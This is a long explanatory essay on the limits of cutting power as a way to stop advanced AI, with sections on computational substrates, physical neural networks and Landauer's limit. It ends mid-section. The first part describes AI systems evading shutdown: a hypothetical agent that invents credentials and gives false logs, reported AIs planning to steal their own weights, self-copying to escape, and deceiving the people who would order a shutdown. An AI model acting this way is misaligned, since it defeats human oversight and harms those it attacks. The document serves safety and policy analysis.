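# Physical substrates for advanced AI and the limits of cutting power as a safety measure

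## The argument that a dangerous AI can be unplugged

A power cutoff stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system by ending the energy supply to the hardware it runs on. People usually propose it as a last resort, for when an AI has escaped its operators' control and gentler measures have failed. The argument is that an AI is a program running on a computer, and a computer without electricity does nothing. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) describes several bills on "kill switches" and emergency buttons from American legislators since July 2026.

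Whether the argument holds depends partly on what the AI runs on. Nearly all AI now runs on electronic silicon chips, but researchers also compute with light, living neurons, molecules and moving mechanical parts. The physical medium whose states and changes carry out a computation is called its *substrate*. Substrates take in energy in different forms, so cutting power may not affect them all in the same way.

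### What running an AI model involves

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine what the model does with an input. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far each output is from the right one, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After weeks or months, the developer has a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

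Running the finished model is called inference. The hardware receives a user's question as a row of numbers, combines them with the model's weights through multiplication and addition, and produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process to produce the next one. A language model is therefore active only while a machine is doing arithmetic with its weights, which is a large part of why cutting the power is appealing.

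The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it, and ordinary processors are slow at it. Developers therefore use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights of one byte each, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and produces 50 tokens a second. Its weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a storage drive the size of a matchbox. But to produce tokens at that speed, the model needs its weights in fast memory right beside the accelerators, and each accelerator has room for a few hundred gigabytes at most. A single running copy therefore needs several accelerators working together, roughly the contents of one large server.

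Companies that serve millions of people run many such copies in data centers, which are buildings full of servers with their own power lines, cooling and network connections. A magazine report in the AI Incident Database describes Colossus, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. The hall is bigger than a dozen football fields, and running it at full power for a year would use as much electricity as 200,000 American homes. Training requires buildings on this scale, but inference needs far less. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes from this that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

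Many current systems are agents, in which a program runs the model in a loop and lets it use tools to browse the web, execute code, send messages and make payments. An agent may act on computers all over the world while its weights sit in one building. Cutting the power to that building stops the agent everywhere, but if only the computers it has been acting on lose power, it can continue on others.

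### Power cutoff and the other ways of stopping an AI

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, defines a "kill switch" in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* (2026) as the ability to interrupt the execution of an agent's action. At least five quite different acts would meet that definition.

| Act | What it changes | What it leaves running | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
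| Software stop command | The model's process | The machine and its network links | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
| Revoking access | Passwords, keys and accounts | The model | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| Disconnecting the network | Cables and routes to the outside | The model, in isolation | Someone misses one path |
| Disabling chips | The accelerators | The rest of the data center | Chips without the feature go on working |
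| Power cutoff | The energy supply | Nothing, once stored energy has run out | Backup power, or hardware in another place |

Disabling chips is the least familiar of these, and it remains a proposal. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, described one version to Hall (2026) in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Every data center chip would need a message from the authorities each minute and would stop working without it, even though the building still had electricity.

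Colgan and colleagues arrange most of these measures in six escalating steps, beginning with monitoring. Disconnecting a site from the electrical grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. Even then, a data center with batteries and generators still has power, and its hardware keeps computing until that energy runs out or someone shuts off the backup supply too.

Their white paper includes a scenario in which less drastic measures fail and a power shutdown has to be considered. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in another company's data center. The original developer cannot issue a stop command because the license gives it no operational control. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It keeps creating credentials for itself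 until no complete list exists, so revocation fails. It also gives the firm false logs throughout. The agent does not have to be superhuman for this to happen, and its hardware is in an identifiable place. Colgan and colleagues think people would most want a power shutdown in this middle range of danger. In a civilizational emergency, they expect legal and organizational obstacles to fall away quickly.

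None of the five acts undoes what an agent has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* (2026) gives the example of a payment, where halting the agent may not cancel an instruction that has already reached another system. According to the same article, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut agents off from the infrastructure running their models, because stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough.

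### Six premises

Written out in full, the claim that people can always unplug a dangerous AI needs six premises:

1. An advanced AI runs only on physical hardware.
2. The hardware stops computing when its energy supply stops.
3. The supply passes through points that people can find and shut.
4. A stopped system does not resume unless people restart it.
5. No copy is running elsewhere.
6. Those able to cut the power will do so in time.

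If all six premises are true, the conclusion follows. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 depends on physics and on how much energy the equipment stores, and premise 3 depends on engineering and geography. Premise 4 depends on what data the machine retains through an outage and on what restarts automatically when power returns. Premise 5 concerns software, which is easy to copy, and premise 6 concerns people.

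The argument also needs all six premises to hold at once, so it is weaker than any one of them looks. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be only about 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual odds.

Some failures are worse than others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is impossible. A site with generators and a full fuel tank belongs in the first category, because the obstacle is finite and people know where it is. An AI with an unknown number of copies on unknown machines is much closer to the second.

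### From Turing to "un-unpluggability"

The idea of controlling intelligent machines by cutting their power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk on May 15, 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than humans. He mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way of keeping the machines in a subservient position. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) reads this as a joke with some common sense in it, suggesting that people might be able to keep control that way. But Turing's sentence begins "Even if we could" and ends by saying that the human species would still feel greatly humbled. He granted the possibility for the sake of argument, without claiming that cutting the power would work. In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent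 Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he expected the machines to take control at some stage and said there would be no question of their dying, which suggests that he had little faith in cutting the power.

In 2023, officials at the British foreign ministry asked a visitor who had come to discuss the risks of AI whether they could just unplug it if it got too dangerous. The answer became a list of six properties that make a system hard to switch off, under the deliberately clumsy name "un-unpluggability". The list covers only the mechanics of shutdown. Whether an AI would have a motive to avoid shutdown is a separate and much-discussed question, and a system pursuing almost any task will do better at it if nobody turns it off. The properties bear on the six premises as follows.

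| Property | Meaning | Premise under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | 6 |
| Imperceptibility | People notice its power, or its harmful ends, too late | 6 |
| Robustness | The system has no single point of failure | 3 and 5 |
| Dependence | People rely on the system and lose something when it stops | 6 |
| Defence | The system can act against those who try to stop it, or deter them | 3 and 6 |
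| Expansionism | The system copies itself, spreads or grows | 5 |

Four of the six concern premise 6, the one about people. Dependence was expected to become a problem first, perhaps as much for emotional reasons as for economic ones, because people who treat an AI as a friend or partner will not want it switched off. The economic reasons are now fairly clear. NDTV reports that Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become harder as institutions automate more of their work, because doing so would stop all the legitimate functions along with the dangerous one.

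A system can be robust without anyone meaning harm, because software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design fault and plan for some of their machines to lose power. According to the list, any one of its properties, in sufficient degree, is enough to make a system very hard to unplug. That seems too strong for robustness alone. Unplugging a system spread over ten known buildings takes ten cutoffs, which is laborious and requires coordination, but it is a different sort of problem only if the system can also hide, resist or spread to an eleventh building.

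*Can we just pull the plug?* (2025) is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The supplement first disputes premise 6, arguing that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centers, so turning off a phone achieves nothing, and the companies that could shut them down would lose revenue by doing so. It reports that companies have already observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, with some regularity, and have dismissed it each time on the grounds that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. It then disputes premise 5, arguing that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until its code was running somewhere else, whether in a rogue state's data center, as smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers, or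 on machines that people would be unwilling to turn off.

The two parts of this answer are not equally well supported. The part about companies concerns conduct that outsiders can observe, and it is supported by someone who thinks a local cutoff is easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that companies lack the right incentives to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and set them back against competitors. The part about escape is a prediction about an AI more capable than the people overseeing it. A model like the one in the example would have to copy out a terabyte unnoticed and then find the equivalent of several accelerators to run on. Smaller copies would ease both difficulties, but the If Anyone Builds It supplement does not say how small a copy could be and still be dangerous.

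### The case for physical control

Much of the skepticism in the press is about switching off AI in general, but the unplugging argument requires stopping only one dangerous system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull" because strong AI systems run across many computers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and data center networks, and that one would have to find all of it before shutting it down. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can switch off all AI, but skeptics concede more about stopping a single system. An NDTV explainer that cites Thierry Poibeau of the French research agency CNRS, who calls the image of a single off button misleading, also says that shutdown works when someone controls the machines and services that the particular system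 depends on.

Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, and says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He calls a global cutoff almost impossible. His position is therefore closer to the supplement's than it sounds. The two differ mainly over whether the system will still be in a known place when people try to cut its power, which is premise 5.

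His view reflects a broader argument that hardware is the most dependable point of control. Software and weights can move over a network in minutes or hours without any inspector seeing them, while accelerators are physical objects. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* (2024) reported that a 2024 paper by researchers from universities and industry, including OpenAI, called the computing power used for AI "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and pointed to the extremely concentrated supply chain that produces it. The three terms mean that outsiders can find the hardware, keep people away from it and count it.

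*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to electricity. It concedes that off-grid generation and computation spread over many machines would weaken any such lever. Its main claim is that even an imperfect control on energy would add protection, because it would fail for partly different reasons than other safeguards. Evaluations miss things, laboratories give way to competition, and smugglers get around chip controls. The best reply comes from Colgan and colleagues, who argue that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that carry the order, and falsify the monitoring that would prompt it. Safeguards that look independent would then fail together, because the system was working to make them fail. Both points can be right, since a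 system can't talk its way past an open circuit breaker but may well persuade someone not to open it.

Everyone in this dispute has in mind an electronic computer that runs on grid power and whose software can be copied perfectly, and premises 2 to 5 are based on that kind of machine. Some of those premises could be false for a substrate that gets its energy from light or nutrients, or that keeps its state without power. A substrate whose learned knowledge nobody can copy could make premise 5 more secure than it is today.

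## What a physical substrate must provide to run advanced AI

Under Premise 1, an advanced AI runs only on physical hardware, but how useful this is depends on what can serve as hardware. If only silicon chips could run an AI, anyone trying to stop one would know what to look for. At the other extreme, some philosophers have argued that an ordinary rock could be said to run any program. If they are right, cutting power could not stop an AI.

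### When a physical system counts as computing

The argument about rocks starts from a definition that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s. Under this definition, a physical system performs a computation whenever its states map onto the states of the computation and each change in the system mirrors a step of the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 in the morning sun. If T and T+2 count as "0" and T+1 and T+3 count as "1", the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, just as a circuit that flips between 0 and 1 would.

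The definition doesn't restrict the labels, so the trick also works for longer programs. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple model of a machine that moves between a limited number of states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *computation implementation cognition*. Both men were attacking the theory that the mind is a kind of program, since if every system computes everything, saying that the brain computes tells us nothing about it.

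Most philosophers of computation have concluded instead that the definition is too loose. Jack Copeland objected that somebody must already have worked out a chatbot's answer before they can label a rock's temperatures as that answer, so the rock has contributed nothing. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, added that a real implementation must be able to behave correctly under conditions that did not occur. A calculator that has just added 2 and 3 would have given 9 if someone had typed 4 and 5, whereas different conditions would only have changed the rock's temperature. Chalmers also requires the system to have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation. His short definition, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, is that a system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's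 formal structure.

Gualtiero Piccinini goes further and counts a mechanism as computing only if its parts have the function of processing states according to rules. One advantage of his account is that it explains why a broken calculator can fail at arithmetic but a rock cannot, since only the calculator has the function of doing arithmetic.

The objection still has defenders. Schweizer keeps Putnam's simple mapping and argues that it threatens only a theory of mind that people should reject anyway. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) replies to Chalmers with the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of a program, which is the series of states the program passes through in one run. But a trace is no use to anyone who wants an AI to do something. A dangerous AI has to respond to messages, files and defenses that nobody predicted, and only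 a mechanism with the right causal structure can do that. Such a mechanism takes up space, and people can find it and damage it.

Some physicists reject even the assumption that software requires hardware, because they hold that the universe fundamentally consists of computation. According to the encyclopedia, there is little positive evidence for this view. Even if it were true, a server would still stop when someone cut its power, so premise 1 would still hold in the sense relevant to the unplugging argument.

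### Substrate independence

A computation is *substrate independent* if its rules refer only to differences between states, not to what the states are made of. A column of figures has the same total on an abacus as on a phone. Digestion, by contrast, requires particular chemicals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same computation can run in mechanical, electronic or magnetic media, provided the medium has enough variable properties that can be organized, accessed and manipulated.

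The argument that advanced AI is substrate independent starts with a proof by Alan Turing. In the 1930s he showed that one machine, now called a universal machine, can carry out any procedure that any other machine of his type can, given the right instructions. Running a language model is such a procedure, so any substrate that supports a universal machine can run one, given enough memory and time. The substrate doesn't have to be electronic. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional hardware for neural networks, describes logic circuits that researchers have built from strands of DNA and from bubbles in narrow channels.

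A second argument is that the brain plans, talks and deceives using salt ions and cells, so silicon cannot be necessary for any of these. This is strong evidence that at least one other substrate can support these abilities, but it doesn't show that every substrate can, or that anyone could manufacture a substitute for the brain.

Researchers have also used GPUs, DNA solutions, optical circuits and fluid channels that carry ions to recognize handwritten digits. The devices often use different methods, and some process only compressed images, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. But they do show that the basic operations of a neural network can take place in very different kinds of matter.

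The best-known critics of substrate independence focus mainly on consciousness. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that the written replies look like a native speaker's. He concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, but he assumed that it could produce good replies. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on properties of living things, such as metabolism, and he distinguishes it from intelligence. If either is right, an AI on silicon may feel and understand nothing, but it could still break into a hospital's network. The unplugging argument concerns what an AI can do, and on that question substrate independence has much less opposition.

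### What the example model needs

"Possible in principle" says little about whether anyone could build such a machine, because Turing's proof ignores how long the computation takes and how much equipment it needs. The example model from the first section, with its terabyte of weights, shows how much these omissions matter. Each weight it uses for a token costs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to:

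50 billion weights × 2 operations × 50 tokens per second = 5 trillion operations per second

This is not much arithmetic for a modern accelerator, but moving the weights is harder. The hardware has to read 50 gigabytes for every token, or 2.5 terabytes a second. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that when a model generates text for one user, the chip fetches each weight and uses it once before fetching the next, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time idle. Models of this kind consist of many subnetworks, known as experts, and send each token to a few of them. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so the other 950 billion weights have to stay in fast memory too.

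The model also needs a working memory that it can rewrite many times a second. There it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, and these can take up more space than the model's weights. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, Patel and Singh calculate 350 gigabytes of weights and 618 gigabytes of intermediate results for a text of 128,000 tokens, though GPT-3 could not handle a text nearly that long. More recent designs need much less working memory, but a substrate without fast rewritable memory still could not run them, however well it stored the weights.

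Altogether, a substrate has to meet at least eight requirements.

| Requirement | What the example model needs | Common difficulty outside conventional electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1 terabyte of weights, plus working memory | Experimental devices hold very few weights |
| Speed | 5 trillion operations a second | Molecules, fluids and vibrations move slowly |
| Nonlinear response | A step after weighted sums that is more than addition | Some materials mostly just add signals together |
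| Adjustable weights | Settings that change in training and then stay put | The shape of a channel or beam is hard to change after manufacture |
| Precision | Errors that stay small through many layers | Noise blurs every signal |
| Input and output | Thousands of numbers in and out at a time | Each conversion to or from electronics costs time and energy |
| Stability | The same behavior next month as today | Materials drift, wear out and react to temperature |
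| Manufacture at scale | Enormous numbers of nearly identical parts | Each copy behaves a little differently |

A substrate may not need high precision to store a model's weights. Noise usually makes analog devices, which represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltage or pressure, less precise than the 32-bit numbers common in digital computing. But *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) points to language models that can match full-precision models even though their weights have only three possible values. The signals passing through a network are harder to round. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few signals are often around a hundred times larger than typical ones, and crude rounding badly damages the results. A noisy material could therefore be precise enough for the weights but not for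 the signals.

A substrate that computes well internally may still be impractical if it is hard to get data in and out. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 pixels, so a network needs 784 separate inputs to read it all at once. Electronics can supply these easily, but Fischer and colleagues call this a major engineering challenge for chips that compute with fluid pressure, where each input may need its own valve or pump. The substrate must also be stable, which Momeni and colleagues describe as arguably one of the most significant challenges for practical use. If a mirror shifts slightly with temperature, the computation changes, and a network that worked in the morning may give wrong answers in the afternoon.

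### How a material can do the arithmetic

In a *physical neural network*, the behavior of a material performs operations that a conventional computer would perform with digital arithmetic. The commonest operation is the weighted sum, in which the network multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

A grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing can compute a weighted sum directly. The inputs are voltages applied to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor equals the voltage times the resistor's conductance (how easily it lets current through), so the conductance acts as the weight. The currents from all the resistors in a column add up in the wire they share. This requires no processor to multiply or add, and the weights don't have to be fetched from a separate memory. Fluid networks can work similarly, with the narrowness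 of each channel setting its weight and the flows adding where channels join. In a network of springs, the stiffness of each spring acts as the weight.

Weighted sums alone are not enough. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one with different weights, so extra layers don't let a device compute anything new, and a single weighted sum cannot solve some simple problems. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. If each input on its own produces 1, a weighted sum must produce 2 when both are on, but the right answer is 0.

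The network therefore needs a *nonlinear* response, in which the effect of two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Many physical systems respond this way. A beam under growing pressure hardly moves until it suddenly buckles. Some valves stay shut until the pressure passes a threshold, and an enzyme works faster as its raw material becomes more plentiful, up to a maximum rate. *A universal approximation theorem for nonlinear resistive networks* (2023) treats the electrical case mathematically. Theorems of this type show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but they don't guarantee that the network will be small enough to build.

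Designers can use these effects in two ways, and the choice determines whether a device could run today's models. The first is to reproduce the operations of a digital network one for one, as the grid of resistors does. Someone could then, in principle, load an existing model's weights into the device. The second is to train the material's natural behavior, which may be faster or use less energy. Momeni and colleagues note that for this second type, it is often unknown what features a material needs to compute anything one might want. Such a device also could not use a weight file from a GPU, because the file describes operations that the material does not perform.

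### Three ways to train a material

Developers train nearly all modern AI with backpropagation, which works backward through the network from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. A digital computer can do this because it stores every weight and every intermediate result. A block of glass or a tank of chemicals keeps no such record, but researchers have found three main ways around this.

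**Training on a digital twin.** Researchers write a simulation of the device, train it with backpropagation, and then set the real device to the trained values. This lets them use all the tools of ordinary machine learning. But no simulation captures every misalignment and impurity, so a network that performs well in the simulation may perform badly in the laboratory, and each copy of the device may need its own calibration. Simulating a physical device also usually takes far more computation than training an ordinary neural network.

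One improvement, physics-aware training, runs the input through the real device, so that the device's actual flaws affect the output, and uses the simulation only to estimate how to change the weights. The simulation can be fairly inaccurate, as long as the estimated changes are in roughly the right direction. Researchers have trained optical, mechanical and electronic systems this way. Momeni and colleagues describe an optical network with 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the example model has 100 million times as many.

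**Reservoir computing** trains a readout over a fixed material. In one experiment that Fischer and colleagues describe, motors moved a soft silicone arm, and bend sensors inside it recorded how it wobbled. The wobbling depended on recent inputs as well as the current one, and combined them nonlinearly. The researchers trained only a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and the system could then predict a chaotic signal. Training took no backpropagation, because standard formulas directly give the best weights for a single weighted sum.

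Almost anything with rich enough behavior can serve as the reservoir, including a bucket of water. The bucket does useful work only because somebody controls its inputs, measures its ripples and trains a readout on the measurements. In contrast, the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail in which the water's countless tiny movements happen to match a human mind for a moment. Because nobody has adjusted the reservoir's material to suit the task, it may have to be much larger than a fully trained network to be equally accurate. Most reservoirs also use software for the readout, so an ordinary computer remains part of the system.

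**Training within the material.** In the most ambitious approach, the device adjusts its own weights through physical processes, which *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) calls "physical self-learning". A leading example is *equilibrium propagation*, which works in systems that settle into a low-energy state, such as a network of springs. Researchers apply an input and let the system settle. Then they nudge the output slightly toward the right answer and let it settle again. The difference between the two states at each adjustable part indicates how that part should change, so no central computer has to calculate the change.

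In practice, each part has to compare its present state with an earlier one that is already gone. Some experiments store the earlier state in external memory, which loses part of the benefit, and others build two copies of the network and run them side by side. The system must also settle twice for every adjustment. Its weights must be easy to change but hold their values afterward, and few materials have both properties.

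If none of these methods suits a device, researchers can treat it as a black box, alter its settings and keep the changes that help. The simplest version alters one weight at a time, so a device with a trillion weights would need a trillion trials for each round of improvements.

According to Momeni and colleagues, an ideal training method would need no mathematical description of the device, would take less time and fewer resources than training a conventional network to the same accuracy, and would cope with noise, drift and differences between copies of the device. They concluded that no known method had all three properties, or even one of them perfectly. *Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the version of their review published in *Nature*, still describes the field as confined to small laboratory demonstrations. They are optimistic about the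 long run, but say that no method has been shown to match backpropagation on large models.

### How the substrates compare

*Beyond Silicon*, an April 2026 preprint, is the broadest recent attempt to compare these substrates. It covers light, DNA, other chemical systems, living cells, vibrating structures, fluids and several unusual kinds of electronic memory. Fischer and colleagues exclude quantum computing and standard silicon chips that imitate the brain's wiring, such as Intel's Loihi. They include ordinary neural networks on conventional processors only as a reference point.

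To compare substrates, they propose two kinds of test that nearly any substrate could attempt: classifying fixed inputs, such as images of digits, and predicting or controlling something that changes over time. They then use published demonstrations to estimate each substrate's speed, energy use per operation, and how readily it can learn. No substrate is best on every measure. For example, light is extremely fast but poor at nonlinear operations, and DNA uses very little energy but takes minutes or hours.

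The speed estimates show how far each substrate is from running the example model. The last two columns follow from assuming that every element performs one operation per cycle and that a token must pass through 100 sequential steps, roughly one for each layer of a large model.

| Substrate | Estimated speed (cycles per second) | Elements needed for 5 trillion operations a second | Time for one token |
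|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon accelerator | 1 billion | 5,000 | 0.1 microseconds |
| Light | 1 billion to 100 billion | 50 to 5,000 | 0.1 microseconds or less |
| Vibrating structures | 1,000 to 1 million | 5 million to 5 billion | 0.1 milliseconds to 0.1 seconds |
| Living neurons | 10 to 1,000 | 5 billion to 500 billion | 0.1 to 10 seconds |
| Fluids in channels | 1 to 100 | 50 billion to 5 trillion | 1 to 100 seconds |
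| DNA | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 5 quadrillion to 500 quadrillion | 28 hours to 4 months |

To produce 50 tokens a second, the model has to finish each one in 20 milliseconds. Slow substrates can partly compensate by doing more at once. Going by the survey's figure of trillions of parallel processes in a microliter, a few milliliters of DNA solution could contain the 5 quadrillion elements in the table. But the steps for each token must still happen one after another, and adding more solution doesn't make them faster. A network with fewer steps would help, and the brain shows how much slow parts can do when the design suits them, but somebody would have to invent and train that different model.

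These figures are very rough. Fischer and colleagues call their values illustrative, and the experiments behind them define the system differently, so some energy figures include pumps or lasers while others cover only the material itself. The survey's literature review also relied partly on AI tools and, for a minority of papers, on abstracts and AI summaries. Such errors could move a substrate up or down the table but are unlikely to account for the trillionfold gap between DNA and silicon.

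The substrates are not equally good at running advanced AI, even though "no substrate dominates." They do well in different niches, such as testing a blood sample or controlling a soft robot, and most of their successes involve tasks that an ordinary phone could handle. The survey says that they are unlikely to displace digital computing as a general platform. Patel and Singh consider light-based computing and brain-inspired chips promising but not ready for production at the scale of the largest models. Momeni and colleagues estimate that physical neural networks would have to be thousands or even millions of times more energy-efficient than digital electronics to be commercially viable.

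So premise 1 holds, and for now the hardware it refers to is electronic. If other substrates enter general use, Fischer and colleagues expect the most successful systems to be hybrids, often with digital components for training, calibration and error correction. Cutting power to those components might not stop the physical processes in the light, fluid or cells, but the system could no longer correct their errors or, in many designs, read their output.

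## How much energy computation needs

According to Premise 2, hardware stops computing when its energy supply stops. A laptop clearly needs a supply, but it is less obvious that every possible substrate does. A server turns practically all the electricity it takes in into heat. The energy still exists, but it is no longer useful, because the warm air coming out cannot power the server again. A pendulum without friction would swing forever and use up no useful energy. Whether every substrate needs a supply therefore depends on whether computing must turn useful energy into heat, as friction does. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified erasing information as one operation that must.

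### The cost of erasing a bit

Imagine a box that holds a single molecule and has a removable partition in the middle. If the molecule is on the left, the box stores a 0, and if it is on the right, a 1. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half whichever side it started on. They can take out the partition, push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains, and put the partition back. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. A gas of one molecule at temperature T has a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Adding up the work while the volume shrinks by half gives:

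W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from half the volume to the full volume, = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter afterward, so all of this work has gone into the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this heat, known as the Landauer limit, comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The same result follows from the second law of thermodynamics, without a piston. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. This argument does not depend on what the bit is made of, so the limit applies equally to light, DNA and living neurons.

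Ordinary computers erase information all the time, mostly as a side effect. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. The weighted sums in a neural network lose information in the same way, because many sets of numbers have the same total.

Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but a refrigerator then has to use energy to pump the heat out. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the limit at -269 °C. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin, which brings the minimum total energy for an erasure back to exactly the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need much more work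 to move the same heat.

### Testing the limit

The heat from erasing one bit is so small that nobody tested Landauer's claim for about fifty years. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. They held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimeter across, in water with a laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead settled at one point or the other, which made it a one-bit memory. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser so the bead could cross between the points, moved the water past it to push it to the right, and turned the laser up again. They recorded the bead with a fast camera and calculated the heat from its movements. Quick erasures released more heat, but as the cycles grew longer, up to tens of seconds, the average leveled off at Landauer's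 limit.

The bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, and an incomplete erasure takes less energy. By their own formula, the minimum is only about 0.37 kT when erasure succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 0.69 kT for a full erasure. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) avoided this problem by using electric forces, updated a hundred times a second, to keep a smaller particle from slipping back. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the energy needed was 0.71 kT, give or take 0.03. A control with nearly the same manipulations but no push to one side, so that the particle ended up on either side at random and no information was erased, took 0.05 kT. The control is the best evidence that the energy is needed for erasing the information and not for moving the particle around.

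Both results are averages, and single erasures sometimes use less energy than the limit because the jostling of the water happens to help. They also exclude the energy used by the equipment. The 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle in the 2014 experiment used more than 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit during a 15-second cycle. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) later extended the test to a single trapped ion, where the principle held after some modification for quantum effects. A few philosophers and physicists still dispute the theory behind the principle. One of them, John Norton, argues that overcoming thermal jostling takes more energy than Landauer's figure, which would strengthen premise 2.

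### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that such a computer is possible in principle. It keeps a record of every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backward, undoing each step until the record is blank again. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge across a resistor erased no information and released much less heat than kT ln 2.

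If a computer could run without using up energy, premise 2 would be false for it. In practice the exception has several costs, and speed is the best understood. An ordinary chip sets a wire to 1 by connecting it to a fixed voltage and sets it back to 0 by draining the charge to ground, so all the energy stored on the wire becomes heat. An *adiabatic* chip raises the voltage gradually and takes the charge back afterward. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the heat from each gradual switch as:

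E = (RC/T) × CV²

Here T is the time the switch takes (not the temperature), R is the resistance of the path, C is the wire's capacity for charge and V is the voltage. Doubling T halves the heat. But transistors leak current the whole time, so a slower switch leaks more. Below a certain speed the extra leakage outweighs the saving, so the total heat never reaches zero. These circuits also need roughly twice as many devices, since most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires.

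An AI agent also needs energy to erase memory. Running backward clears the intermediate results, but the agent keeps receiving new messages and web pages, and it must either store them all forever or erase some. Correcting errors also erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into a single right one, and a machine that computes for months cannot do without correction. No known substrate avoids all of these energy requirements, so none can compute indefinitely without energy.

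A reversible chip also wouldn't run for long on the energy circulating inside it. If it recovered half its energy on each cycle and ran at a billion cycles a second, it would have about a thousandth of that energy left ten cycles, or ten nanoseconds, after the supply ended. If it recovered 99.9%, it would reach the same point in about seven microseconds.

### Reversible and thermodynamic chips

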